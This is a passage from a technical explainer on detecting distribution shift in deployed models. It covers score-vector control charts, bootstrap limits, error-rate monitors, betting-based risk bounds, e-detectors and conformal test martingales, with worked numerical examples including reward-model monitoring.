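The matrix I, the Fisher information of a single case, is positive definite unless some input is an exact linear combination of the others. When it is positive definite, a small change in any parameter moves the mean score vector away from zero. Zhang and colleagues derive this for generalised linear models, a family that includes linear, logistic and Poisson regression. They extend it to neural networks that supply the prediction in such a model, provided different parameters give different predictions.

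In the running example, X is 0 or 1 equally often and the label probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8. The information matrix has 0.125 in the top left corner and 0.08 everywhere else. If the log-odds of a positive label rise by 0.1 at both inputs, Δ is (0.1, 0) and the formula gives a mean score vector of (0.0125, 0.0080), close to the exact value of (0.0124, 0.0078).

Computing a score vector takes little extra work. In a neural network it takes one backward pass, the same operation developers run on every batch during training.

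### From score vectors to an alarm

The developer first checks the source data, because a model fitted to a period when the parameters were changing is a poor baseline. The developer fits a preliminary model to all the source cases and runs the chart on them in time order. If the early cases differ from the later ones, the developer can discard the early ones. If the chart shows a seasonal pattern, adding inputs that account for the season may remove it. The developer then refits the model and reruns the chart, repeating these steps until the chart looks stable.

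Next, the developer splits the stable data by time. The earlier part serves to fit the final model, and the later part is held out to set the alarm limit. For every held-out case, and later for every new case, the developer computes the score vector s_t at the fitted parameters and updates an exponentially weighted average:

z_t = λs_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}.

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and the average covers roughly the last 1/λ cases. A small λ smooths out more noise, which helps detect small changes but delays detection of large ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting λ no higher than 1/D if an alarm isn't needed within the first D cases after a change.

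Hotelling's T² then reduces the averaged vector to one number:

T²_t = (z_t − s̄)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (z_t − s̄).

Here s̄ is the mean score vector of the held-out cases and Σ̂ is the covariance matrix of the training cases' score vectors. If Σ̂ also came from the held-out cases, it would be fitted to the same cases that set the limit, so the limit would be too low and false alarms too frequent. If s̄ came from the training cases, any slight change between the training and held-out data would inflate T² on the held-out cases, so the limit would be too high and real changes harder to detect.

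The developer chooses a false-alarm rate α, such as 0.1%, and sets the control limit so that T² exceeds it for a fraction α of the held-out cases. A new case then raises an alarm if it pushes T² above the limit. A penalty on large weights doesn't change the procedure, because it adds the same constant to every score vector and subtracting s̄ removes it. If the developer gave rare cases extra weight when fitting the model, their score vectors need the same extra weight.

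With λ = 0.01 in the running example, T² averages about 0.01 while nothing changes. If z_t is roughly normal, T² exceeds 0.069 in 0.1% of cases. After a change to population B, where the error rate stays at 15%, T² climbs towards 0.087. Without noise, it would cross the 0.069 limit after about 220 cases. After a change to population C, T² climbs towards 0.35 and, without noise, would cross the limit after about 60 cases. The rise of 0.1 in the log-odds would add only 0.001 to T², so a chart with this λ would rarely detect it.

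### Which parameter moved

T² doesn't show which parameter changed. Plotting each component of the averaged score vector separately doesn't reliably show it either, because a change in one parameter usually moves several components. In population B only the intercept changes, but the mean score vector is (0.10, 0.05), so the slope's component moves too. In population C both parameters change, but the intercept's component stays at zero, as in the CUSUM example.

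Multiplying by the inverse information undoes this mixing. Since E[s] ≈ I Δ,

Δ ≈ I⁻¹ E[s].

Zhang and colleagues call this Fisher decoupling. They multiply each score vector by I⁻¹ and plot an exponentially weighted average of each component on its own chart, with upper and lower limits. The direction of the movement indicates whether the parameter rose or fell, and the shape indicates whether the change was sudden or gradual. The table compares the true change with the decoupled estimate, which is calculated from exact mean score vectors and so has no sampling noise. Each pair gives the intercept, then the slope.

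| Change | True change in parameters | Mean score vector | Decoupled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds up 0.1 at both inputs | (+0.10, 0) | (0.012, 0.008) | (+0.10, −0.01) |
| Source to population B | (+0.81, 0) | (0.10, 0.05) | (+1.11, −0.49) |
| Source to population C | (+1.35, −2.33) | (0, −0.10) | (+2.22, −3.47) |

The estimate is nearly exact for the small change. In population C it overstates both changes but gets their directions right. In population B it shows a fall in a slope that did not change. The formula treats the logistic curve as a straight line, which is a poor approximation when a probability doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. After an alarm for a large change, it is safer to refit the model on the new cases and compare the coefficients directly.

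Decoupling matters most when inputs are correlated. In credit-card data, two risk scores with a correlation of 0.45 had similar charts before decoupling and clearly different ones afterwards. If the model is trained with a penalty on large weights, there are two versions of I. Using the covariance matrix of the score vectors estimates the change in the true parameters, while using the average curvature of the penalised loss estimates the change in the penalised parameter estimates. Without a penalty, the two versions are the same if the model has the right form.

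The same charts apply to a reward model with frozen features, where decoupling can help distinguish noisier judges from judges with new priorities. In the earlier example with source weights of 2 and 1, if the judges' noise grows by 10%, the decoupled estimate is (−0.19, −0.09). Both weights have shrunk by roughly the same proportion, which points to noise rather than new priorities.

### What can mislead the chart

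The argument that the mean score vector moves assumes that the change is small and the model has the right form. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) proves a version that needs neither assumption. If the best-fitting parameters of the new population differ from those of the source, the mean score vector at the source parameters is not zero. The proof assumes that the expected log-likelihood has zero gradient at only one point, its maximum. Logistic regression satisfies this whenever its parameters are identifiable. A neural network generally doesn't, so after a large change the old parameters could, by an unlikely coincidence, lie at another point where the mean score vector is zero.

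The theorem concerns best-fitting parameters, so covariate shift alone can raise an alarm if the model's form is wrong. It can also cause false alarms when the form is right. The score vector still has mean zero, but its covariance depends on which inputs occur, and the distribution of T², which is quadratic in the scores, depends on both the mean and the covariance. In population A, X = 1 in 90% of cases instead of 50%, and the relation between X and the label is unchanged. The average of T² stays the same, but more of the variation lies in one direction, so large values become more common. A limit set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate then gives about 0.6%.

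Zhang and colleagues argue that the decoupled charts, which each track a single parameter, are less prone to such false alarms, and they recommend using them alongside T². This holds in population A, where both decoupled charts vary less than they did in the source. But if X is 0 in 90% of cases instead, the variance of the intercept's chart rises by 80%, and a limit meant to give 0.1% false alarms gives about 1.4%, which is worse than T². The more dependable advantage of the decoupled charts is that an analyst can use them to judge whether the average has moved or only swings more widely.

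A similar problem arises in linear regression when the spread of the errors changes. The score vector is εx/σ², where ε is the error and σ² its variance in the source. If the variance doubles but the coefficients stay the same, the mean score vector remains zero. T² still doubles on average, so it may well raise a false alarm about the coefficients. A developer who cares about the spread can treat σ² as another parameter. Its component of the score vector is (ε²/σ² − 1)/(2σ²), whose mean changes with the variance.

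Wu and Apley note that the method doesn't apply to random forests and boosted trees, because they have no likelihood that is differentiable in a fixed set of parameters. A tree splits cases at thresholds, such as age 50. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes no predictions, but when the threshold passes a case, the prediction for that case jumps.

### Models with more weights than cases

Computing T² requires inverting the covariance matrix Σ̂, which is impossible when there are more parameters than training cases. Even with more cases than parameters, Σ̂ may be so close to singular that tiny sampling errors dominate T².

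Zhang and colleagues add a small constant δ to every diagonal entry. In a direction where the score vectors have variance v, T² then divides by v + δ instead of v. With δ = 0.01, a direction with variance 1 keeps 99% of its influence on T², while the multiplier for a direction with variance 0.0001 falls from 10,000 to 99. Zhang and colleagues prefer this to discarding the directions with the least variance, because a chart without those directions cannot respond to a change in them.

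Another solution is to monitor only the last layer. Wu and Apley do this for a network with four hidden layers and about 5,800 weights. They train all the weights but monitor the score vector for only the 33 in the last layer, treating the earlier layers as a fixed transformation of the inputs. This keeps the covariance matrix small however deep the network is. For a reward model, this amounts to monitoring a logistic regression on frozen features, although a last layer with several thousand features may still need the added constant.

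A last-layer chart can miss some changes completely. In a classifier with two categories, the last layer's score vector is the residual Y − p multiplied by the features, so its mean moves only if the residuals become correlated with a feature or no longer average zero. Suppose the features carry no information about a patient's age, and a disease becomes more common among older patients and correspondingly less common among younger ones. The residuals rise for older patients and fall for younger ones, but they cancel on average at every value of the features. The chart doesn't signal, and refitting the last layer wouldn't reveal the change either, because no weights on those features could represent it.

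### When many weight settings give the same function

In most neural networks, different weights can produce the same predictions. For example, a rectified linear unit, a common type of hidden unit, outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into the unit and halving those out of it leaves every prediction unchanged, as does swapping two hidden units together with all their connections. "The parameters have changed" is therefore ambiguous for a network, and a developer can't compare weights from separate training runs one by one.

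A score chart avoids part of this problem because it never refits the model. It evaluates every case at the same weights, where the mean score vector is zero if the relation hasn't changed and the model's form is right, even though many other weight settings would predict equally well. Moving the weights in a direction that leaves all predictions the same doesn't change the log-likelihood, so the score vector has no component in that direction that could cause an alarm.

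Because the log-likelihood is flat in some directions, the information matrix has no inverse and infinitely many parameter changes Δ satisfy E[s] = I Δ, so there is no unique diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the parameters are identifiable, meaning that different values always give different predictions. Adding a constant to the diagonal of the matrix makes the calculation possible, but it favours small changes over equally valid larger ones. A chart of a single hidden weight then partly reflects this bias towards small changes.

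The change in the predictions is still well defined for small changes in the weights. If g(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, a weight change Δ changes the output at input x by approximately g(x)ᵀΔ. Every Δ that satisfies the equation gives the same g(x)ᵀΔ for the kinds of inputs that occur in the data, because the solutions differ only in directions that don't affect those predictions. A developer can therefore ask which inputs now need a higher or lower prediction, even though there is no single answer to which weights changed.

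### A control limit without held-out data

A low false-alarm rate requires many held-out cases. With 1,000 held-out cases and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the control limit is essentially the largest T² among them. Each value also averages about 100 cases when λ = 0.01, so the values overlap heavily and the held-out sample contains only about ten separate averages. Wu and Apley estimate that this false-alarm rate requires at least 10,000 held-out cases, none of which can be used to fit the model. In one of their simulations with 2,000 cases, half of them held out, the actual rate exceeded 6%.

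They replace the held-out data with a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing cases from the existing data at random, with replacement. A plain bootstrap would fit the model once to all n cases, draw long artificial streams from their score vectors, and read the limit off the resulting T² values. This makes the limit too low because it treats the fitted parameters as exact. In reality they contain estimation error, so the mean score vector of new cases is slightly off zero even if nothing has changed. The offset is the same for every new case, and no amount of averaging over them removes it. (The held-out method largely cancels it, because s̄ contains the same offset.)

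The size of the problem depends on λ and n. In units of the information matrix, the long-run variance of z_t is λ/(2 − λ) from the new cases plus 1/n from estimation error. With λ = 0.001 and n = 2,000, each term is about 0.0005. The plain bootstrap reproduces only the variation in new cases, so its limit is half what it should be. For a model with two parameters, the false-alarm rate would be about 3% instead of 0.1%. With λ = 0.01, the limit is only 9% too low, because the new cases contribute much more variance than estimation error does.

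To include the estimation error, Wu and Apley nest one bootstrap inside another:

1. Fit the model to all n cases and choose its tuning settings, such as the penalty on large weights.
2. Draw n cases with replacement and refit the model to them with the same settings. About 63.2% of the original cases appear in the draw at least once. The remaining 36.8% play the part of new data.
3. Compute the score vectors of those remaining cases at the refitted parameters. Draw many artificial streams from them, and compute z_t and T² along each stream.
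4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, perhaps 100 times with 200 streams each. At each position in the stream, set the limit at the value that a share α of all the T² values exceeds.

Without a correction, this limit is too high. Each set of streams comes from only 0.368n cases, whose average score vector has a sampling error of its own. That adds 1/(0.368n), or about 2.72/n, to the variance, so the total excess over λ/(2 − λ) is 3.72/n when it should be 1/n. Once the chart has been running for a while, the nested bootstrap overstates the variance by the factor

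k = [λ/(2 − λ) + 3.72/n] / [λ/(2 − λ) + 1/n].

With λ = 0.01 and n = 2,000, k is 1.25, and with λ = 0.001 it is 2.4. Wu and Apley divide each simulated z_t by the square root of k before computing T². They don't adjust the z_t of real new cases. (Their abstract describes the uncorrected nested bootstrap as underestimating the variability, but their theorem shows that it overestimates it.)

The resulting limit starts low and rises as new cases arrive, because the average starts at zero and takes time to reach its normal range of variation. Once the limit levels off, the developer can stop recomputing it. When labels arrive in batches, Wu and Apley recommend shuffling each batch and processing its cases one at a time.

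Refitting is the main computational burden. For the network with 5,800 weights, 50 refits and the streams drawn from them took 3.2 minutes on one machine, or about 0.7 minutes when divided among ten parallel jobs. Refitting a large language model 50 times would be impractical for most developers. A reward model with frozen features needs only 50 refits of its last layer, which take little compute. Refitting only the last layer ignores error in the features, but that matters little if the developer treats the features as given and trained them on separate data.

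The false-alarm rate in both methods applies to each case separately. If nothing changes over 10,000 cases, a chart with a rate of 0.1% will exceed its limit about ten times on average, usually in runs because neighbouring averages share most of their cases. A fluctuation test provides a stronger guarantee, a 5% chance of any false alarm over the whole series. Control chart limits are often chosen to give a stated average time until the first false alarm, but Wu and Apley found that doing this with a nested bootstrap took too much computation.

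The derivation of the correction also assumes that cases are independent and that the model has the right form. The limit worked well in the paper's simulation of a network that only approximated a physical system, which is encouraging about the second assumption. Independence may be a bigger difficulty with preference data. If one judge labels 50 pairs in a row, that judge's habits push the real average further from zero than it would go with randomly drawn pairs, so the bootstrap limit will be too low. Held-out pairs in their original order preserve this dependence, which is a reason to prefer the older method when labelled pairs are plentiful.

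## Watching performance as cases arrive

A score-vector chart can raise an alarm in population B, where the parameters have changed but the classifier makes no more mistakes than before. A developer who cares only about mistakes can track the model's losses instead. Tracking losses requires labelled cases but no likelihood or gradients, so it also works for boosted trees and for models that the developer can query but not inspect.

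### Early error-rate monitors

The early monitors came from research on data streams, where a program learns continually and has to decide when to discard what it has learned. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) introduced the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, in *Learning with Drift Detection*. After i cases, DDM computes the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard error, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). It stores the values from when p_i + s_i was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares a change at p_min + 3s_min. The program then learns a new model from the cases that have arrived since the warning.

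Suppose the classifier from the running example processes 1,000 source cases with a 15% error rate and is then used on population C, where its error rate is 35%. If errors occurred at exactly these rates, DDM would detect a change after about 130 cases from C. After 10,000 source cases, it would need about 370 cases from C, because the old cases dilute the new errors.

Baena-García and colleagues proposed the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) in 2006 to detect gradual changes. It tracks the number of cases between consecutive errors, adds twice the standard deviation of these gaps to their mean, and compares the result with its highest value so far. A fall below 95% of that value triggers a warning, and a fall below 90% counts as a change. These limits don't depend on the amount of data, so chance alone can easily cause a false alarm early on. At an error rate of 15%, for example, the mean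 of 100 gaps has a standard error of about 9% of its value.

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing*, let the data decide how far back to look. Their method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent losses and tries many ways of cutting it into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. It drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

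√(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

While nothing changes, ADWIN's window grows and its estimate of the error rate becomes more precise. After a change, the window shrinks until it holds mostly new cases. If the true error rate is constant, the probability that ADWIN wrongly shortens the window at any one step is at most δ. Because ADWIN takes a step after every case, the probability that this happens at least once over the whole run may exceed δ.

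### The problem of repeated testing

A developer who runs a separate 5% test on each day's cases has a 5% chance of a false alarm on the first day. If nothing changes and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ⁿ after n days. It is 51% after two weeks, 79% after 30 days and 99% after 90 days.

This growth is slower when each day's test uses all the accumulated cases, because successive tests share most of their data, but it doesn't stop. Measured in standard errors, the gap between a sample average and the true mean keeps fluctuating and will eventually exceed any fixed limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated flips of a coin with a 60% chance of heads and computed an ordinary lower confidence bound with a 10% error rate. The bound was wrong in at most 10% of runs when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they kept checking as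 the flips came in, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

The obvious correction is to divide the error allowance among the checks, but the result depends heavily on how the developer divides it. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried giving the i-th check a share of δ/2^i, with a check after every 25 flips. These shares shrink so fast that the stricter requirement at each check cancels the benefit of more data, and the margin of error never falls below about 0.11. Shares proportional to 1/i² let the margin shrink, but it is still wider than necessary because this kind of correction does not account for the overlap between successive tests.

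The score-vector charts allow a fixed rate of false alarms per case, so false alarms add up over a long run. The method in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) guarantees a minimum average run length, the expected number of cases before the first false alarm. A sequential test gives a stricter guarantee by limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm. A long average run length may be enough for a developer who can check an alarm in ten minutes, but the stricter guarantee is more useful if every alarm takes a model out of service.

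### A bound on the running risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas built a monitor with the stricter guarantee. Its null hypothesis concerns the running risk, which is the average of the model's expected losses on all target cases so far:

R̄_t = (R₁ + … + R_t) / t.

Here R_i is the expected loss on the i-th case, and the population may change from one case to the next. The null hypothesis is that R̄_t never exceeds the source risk R_S by more than a tolerance ε. The developer knows neither risk exactly and replaces each with a cautious bound:

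- U is an upper bound on the source risk, computed once from held-out source cases. It is too low with probability at most δ_S.
- L_t is a lower bound on the running risk, updated as labels arrive. The probability that it is ever too high, at any time, is at most δ_T.

The monitor raises an alarm when L_t > U + ε. Suppose the null hypothesis is true, so R̄_t ≤ R_S + ε at all times. If both bounds are correct, then L_t ≤ R̄_t ≤ R_S + ε ≤ U + ε, and there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong, which has a probability of at most δ_S + δ_T. If δ_S and δ_T are both 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

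For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the source risk equal to the average loss on n held-out cases plus a margin of √(ln(1/δ_S)/(2n)). With δ_S = 2.5%, the margin is 0.043 for 1,000 cases and 0.014 for 10,000. Collecting more target cases doesn't reduce this margin, so a small held-out set limits what the monitor can detect no matter how long it runs. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable losses possible, and bounds that adapt to the observed variance are tighter. In one simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, these tighter bounds reduced the margin for 1,000 cases to about 0.025.

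The lower bound is harder to construct because it has to hold at all times simultaneously. One method uses an imaginary bettor. To test whether the target risk could be as low as m, the bettor starts with a capital of 1 and bets that losses will exceed m on average. After each loss Z_i, the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ_i(Z_i − m),

where the bettor chooses λ_i before seeing Z_i. If the true risk is m or less, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the expected capital never exceeds 1. Ville's inequality then says that the capital has a probability of at most δ_T of ever reaching 1/δ_T. With δ_T = 2.5%, the developer can rule out m once the capital reaches 40. L_t is the lowest value of m not yet ruled out.

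In the running example, 1,000 source cases with 15% errors give U = 0.193. With a tolerance of 0.05, the monitor has to rule out a target error rate of 0.243. If every target case comes from population C, the best fixed bet grows the capital by about 2.9% per case, so the capital reaches 40 after about 130 cases. The monitor should not raise an alarm for population A, whose 19% error rate is within the tolerance, or for population B.

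This betting bound assumes that all target cases have the same risk. When the risk drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound that adapts to the observed variance and covers the running average of the risk. Both bounds require bounded losses, because a single rare, enormous loss could otherwise dominate the average. This rules out log loss, but the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, can be used instead. In population B, the Brier score rises from 0.125 to 0.135. This rise is smaller than the Hoeffding margin for 10,000 source cases, so these bounds would probably miss it even with a tolerance of zero. The parameter tests easily detected the same change with 1,000 cases from each population.

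The method works with labels that arrive late or in batches. A developer can set the threshold as a percentage increase in risk or as a fixed level, such as an accuracy of 80%. MAPIE, a Python library for measuring the uncertainty of predictions, implements the method.

For a reward model, the natural loss is 1 when the model and the judge rank two responses differently and 0 when they agree. An alarm may then mean only that the judges have become noisier, as in the earlier example. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) also applies a betting test to models that score responses, including process reward models, which rate each step of an AI agent's work. Its null hypothesis is that a particular run will succeed, so an alarm is a reason to stop that run and doesn't indicate a change in the population.

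### What an average over all past cases hides

The running risk gives a case from last year the same weight as one from today. Suppose labels arrive in equal batches, the risk stays at its source level for 900 batches, and it then rises by 0.10. After k more batches, the running risk exceeds the source risk by

0.10k / (900 + k).

This exceeds a tolerance of 0.05 only when k reaches 900. Until then the null hypothesis is true, so even a developer who knew every risk exactly would have no reason to raise an alarm. The statistical margins delay the alarm further.

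In general, if the change comes after T batches and raises the risk by Δ, the running risk passes the tolerance ε after Tε/(Δ − ε) more batches. A smaller rise of 0.06 after 900 batches would take another 4,500 batches to detect. The delay is proportional to T, so the longer a model has worked well, the longer the monitor takes to respond when the model stops working well. The monitor may miss a temporary problem entirely. If the risk rises by 0.10 after 900 batches and returns to normal 600 batches later, the running risk never exceeds the source risk by more than 0.04, which is below the tolerance.

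*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* defends the running average on the grounds that the goal is to detect persistent degradation, not momentary violations. That is reasonable if brief lapses do little harm. But the delay formula shows that a persistent rise in risk can also go unreported for a long time, so a developer who uses this monitor should at least restart it regularly.

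### Windows, restarts and e-detectors

An average over only the latest 200 batches would exceed the tolerance 100 batches after the rise of 0.10. But a short window holds few cases, so its margin of error is wide. If each batch is a single case, Hoeffding's margin for 200 cases is about 0.10 even for a single check, and checking many windows requires a wider margin. A longer window would detect the rise later. Shin and colleagues point out that, for a fixed false-alarm rate, the best window size depends on the size of the change, which the developer doesn't know.

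Another solution is to start a new sequential test at every case and raise an alarm when any of them rejects. The test that starts just after the change includes no earlier cases to dilute the evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas note a result by Lorden from 1971: if each test has a probability of at most δ of ever raising a false alarm, the combined procedure runs for at least 1/δ cases on average before a false alarm. With δ = 5%, that guarantees an average of only 20 cases, so this method needs a much smaller δ. It is also slow to compute, because after 10,000 cases there are 10,000 tests to update.

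The e-detectors of Shin and colleagues make restarts efficient. In the simplest version, a new bettor enters at every case with a capital of 1, and all the bettors place the same bet. If L_n is the factor by which the n-th case multiplies each bettor's capital, their total capital is

M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1).

Instead of tracking the whole collection of tests, the developer can therefore track the bettors' total capital, M_n, and raise an alarm when it reaches 1/α. If nothing has changed, each bettor's expected capital is at most 1, so the expected total at the time of the alarm is at most the expected number of bettors who have entered. That total is at least 1/α, so the average run length is also at least 1/α. Another version tracks only the richest bettor's capital, as a CUSUM chart does. The total always reaches the same threshold at least as early.

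The bettors can also provide the stricter guarantee. If their starting capitals add up to no more than 1, the probability that their total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A bettor who enters late then starts with very little, so detection takes longer. Shin and colleagues find that this delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, while the running average's delay grows in proportion to that time.

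The table compares the methods when the classifier in the running example moves from the source to population C. All the methods use the threshold of 0.243. The e-detectors' guarantees assume that the upper bound on the source risk is correct. In the last row, the bettor who enters at case j starts with 1/(j(j + 1)). The figures for e-detectors assume the best fixed bet and ignore noise.

| Method | Cases needed if the change comes after 900 cases | Cases needed if it comes after 9,000 |
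|---|---|---|
| Running risk passes the threshold, before any statistical margin | 780 | 7,800 |
| E-detector, average run length of at least 20,000 | 350 | 350 |
| E-detector, at most a 2.5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 600 | 760 |

An e-detector therefore avoids most of the dilution without giving up the stricter guarantee. It also tests a different null hypothesis, that the risk of every case is at or below the threshold. A temporary harmful period can trigger it even if the average risk over all time stays acceptable.

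Two related methods focus on recent performance. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) compute one set of confidence intervals forwards from the start and another backwards from the present, and declare a change when the two no longer overlap. The larger the rise in loss, the shorter the expected delay in detecting it. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) use betting to test whether a bounded risk has exceeded its permitted level.

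### Adding machine-made labels

All these monitors need true labels, which are often scarce, while unlabelled cases are plentiful. Prediction-powered monitoring uses a second model to label the unlabelled cases and corrects for its mistakes with a few true labels. At each time step, it estimates the risk as

(mean true loss on labelled cases) + η × (mean machine loss on unlabelled cases − mean machine loss on labelled cases).

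A machine loss is the deployed model's loss measured against a machine-made label. Suppose the model's error rate against machine-made labels is 12% on the unlabelled cases and 13% on the labelled cases. Against the true labels, its error rate on the labelled cases is 18%. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 18 + 12 − 13 = 17%.

If the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, the difference between the two machine losses averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased even if the machine-made labels are poor, though poor labels make it less precise. Suppose each step has one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases, the true error rate is 15%, and the machine loss differs from the true loss in 5% of cases, equally often in each direction. The variance of the estimate falls from 0.128 with true labels alone to 0.059 with η = 1, and to 0.050 with the best η, about 0.75. If the machine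 losses had the same error rate but were unrelated to the true ones, η = 1 would roughly double the variance, and the best η would be zero.

The developer can estimate the best η for each step using only data from earlier steps, because using the current step's data could introduce a bias. The risk estimates then go into the same kind of lower bound as before, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is again at most δ_S + δ_T. Some of the gain is lost because the bound has to allow for the wider range of estimates that the correction makes possible. With η = 1, they can lie anywhere from −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

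The paper's guarantee holds for any second model and any pattern of shift, but the labelled cases must be a random sample of the cases at each step, even though the paper describes the guarantee as free of assumptions. If true labels exist only for answers that users complained about, the correction will be wrong. In an experiment with a question-answering model, the method raised its alarm after about 500 steps, compared with 530 for true labels alone. The running risk had passed the tolerance at step 280, so most of the delay remained.

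For reward models, an AI judge could label most preference pairs and people could label a small random sample. The monitor would then track the reward model's agreement with people, even if the AI judge had systematic biases.

### Doing without new labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt the running-risk monitor to work without new labels. They train a second model on labelled source cases to predict the size of the first model's error from the input. Its predictions are often poor, so they use it only to flag cases that probably have a large error. On further labelled source cases, they choose two thresholds, one above which a true error counts as large and one above which a predicted error counts as a flag. They choose them to catch as many large errors as possible while keeping the share of flags that are wrong below a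 limit, such as 20%.

In use, the monitor tracks the share of cases it flags as having a large error. Subtracting the share of cases wrongly flagged gives a lower bound on the share that do have a large error. The wrongly flagged share can't be measured in the target population without labels, so Amoukou and colleagues subtract the source figure instead. Their guarantee therefore assumes that, averaged over time, wrongly flagged cases make up no larger a share of all target cases than of all source cases.

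This assumption can fail under ordinary covariate shift. Suppose the monitor flags 10% of source cases and 80% of those flags are correct, so 2% of all cases are wrongly flagged. If inputs of the flagged kind become twice as common and nothing else changes, the wrongly flagged share rises to 4%. The monitor still subtracts only 2% from the 20% it now flags, so its lower bound on the share of cases with a large error is 18%, although it has correctly flagged only 16%. An alarm would still be justified here, because the correctly flagged share has risen from 8% to 16%. But the inflated bound could cause a false alarm if the true rise were close to the tolerance. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption doesn't always hold exactly and report that violations were small in their experiments.

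Concept shift can also make the monitor miss a harmful change completely. Its flags depend only on the inputs, so in population C it would flag the same share of cases as in the source while the error rate rose from 15% to 35%. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover missed changes. Even for natural shifts between American states and years in census data, the method detected only 48% of the harmful ones, though only 1.9% of its alarms were false.

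### Betting against an unchanged population

Conformal test martingales use betting to test the broader hypothesis that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable.

The developer gives each case a score for how badly it fits the model, such as the gap between the prediction and the label. The conformal p-value of a new case is the share of cases, including the new one, whose score is at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If new cases begin to fit the model badly, small p-values become more common.

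A bettor starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next p-value will be small or large. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the capital by 1 + e(p − 0.5), where e is −1 for a bet on small values, 1 for a bet on large values and 0 for no bet. With e = −1, a p-value of 0.1 raises the capital by 40%, and a p-value of 0.9 lowers it by 40%. The bettor can divide the capital among the three options and shift it according to past results, so the developer doesn't have to choose one in advance. If the p-values are evenly spread, no strategy makes a profit on average, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

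The capital measures evidence that the population has changed, not the harm done by the change. In the running example, suppose the score is the gap between the predicted probability and the label, each p-value is computed against a large set of source cases, and the bettor always bets that the p-values will be small. Without noise, the capital would reach 100 after about 35 cases from population A and about 100 cases from population C. The alarm would come almost three times sooner in A, although the error rate rises by only 4 points there and by 20 in C.

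In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, these martingales usually missed an early, sudden shift that cut accuracy by more than 10 points. They couldn't detect a shift that came before monitoring began, because all the observed cases came from the new population. The capital followed similar paths under slow harmful drift and slow harmless drift. It can also start to fall as new cases accumulate and the changed population becomes the standard of comparison. Using a fixed set of source cases for comparison, as in the running example, avoids the problems caused by a lack of source data, but the capital still doesn't measure harm.

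### Adapting to covariate shift

Prinster and colleagues change the hypothesis the bettor bets against, so that a mild covariate shift no longer counts as evidence. They compute each p-value with the source cases weighted in proportion to g(x)/f(x), where f and g are the input densities in the source and target populations. In population A, inputs with X = 1 are 1.8 times as common as in the source, and inputs with X = 0 are a fifth as common. Weights of 1.8 and 0.2 therefore give the source cases the same mix of inputs as A. Because labels depend on inputs in the same way in both populations, the p-values are evenly spread again and the bettor can't expect a profit.

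The null hypothesis is now that the relation between input and label is unchanged and that the estimated density ratio is correct. The bettor can profit if either is false, which happens after a concept shift or when new inputs lie outside the source range. For example, reweighting data from patients under 60 cannot show how well a model should fit patients over 80.

To tell these causes apart, WATCH runs a separate martingale on the inputs alone. Its score measures how far a new input is from its nearest neighbours. When this input martingale passes a threshold, WATCH stops adding new cases to the comparison set and trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The classifier's probabilities supply the density ratio, which WATCH updates with each case. The combination of alarms then suggests a diagnosis:

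- If only the input martingale signals, the inputs have changed mildly and the weights have adapted to the change.
- If only the main martingale signals, the relation of label to input has changed.
- If both signal, the inputs have moved too far for the weights to adapt.

In experiments on medical expenditure data, the two martingales gave the expected diagnosis for one shift of each kind. The method also detected concept shifts more than three times faster than Podkopaev and Ramdas's running-risk test on each of three datasets. The diagnosis is less reliable when several things change at once. A concept shift combined with a mild covariate shift also raises an alarm in both martingales, so the rule would wrongly attribute the change to the inputs. If the input martingale has too little data to raise an alarm, the rule may report a concept shift when the inputs are the cause.

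The false-alarm guarantee requires the p-values to be independent as well as evenly spread. Early versions of the WATCH paper claimed that correct weights always ensured this. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations and added the condition that each new case may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. This condition holds under the null hypothesis that WATCH tests in practice, so their experimental results remain valid. A more practical limitation is that errors in the estimated density ratio can cause an alarm even when the relation is unchanged and the inputs are within range.

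Adapting to covariate shift also means accepting some loss of performance. In population A, the weighted martingale raises no alarm even though the error rate has risen from 15% to 19%. This is sensible if refitting the model is the only possible response, because refitting wouldn't help in A. But a hospital that has promised an error rate below 17% would still need to know about the increase, so it has to monitor the error rate directly.

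## What can be tested without labels

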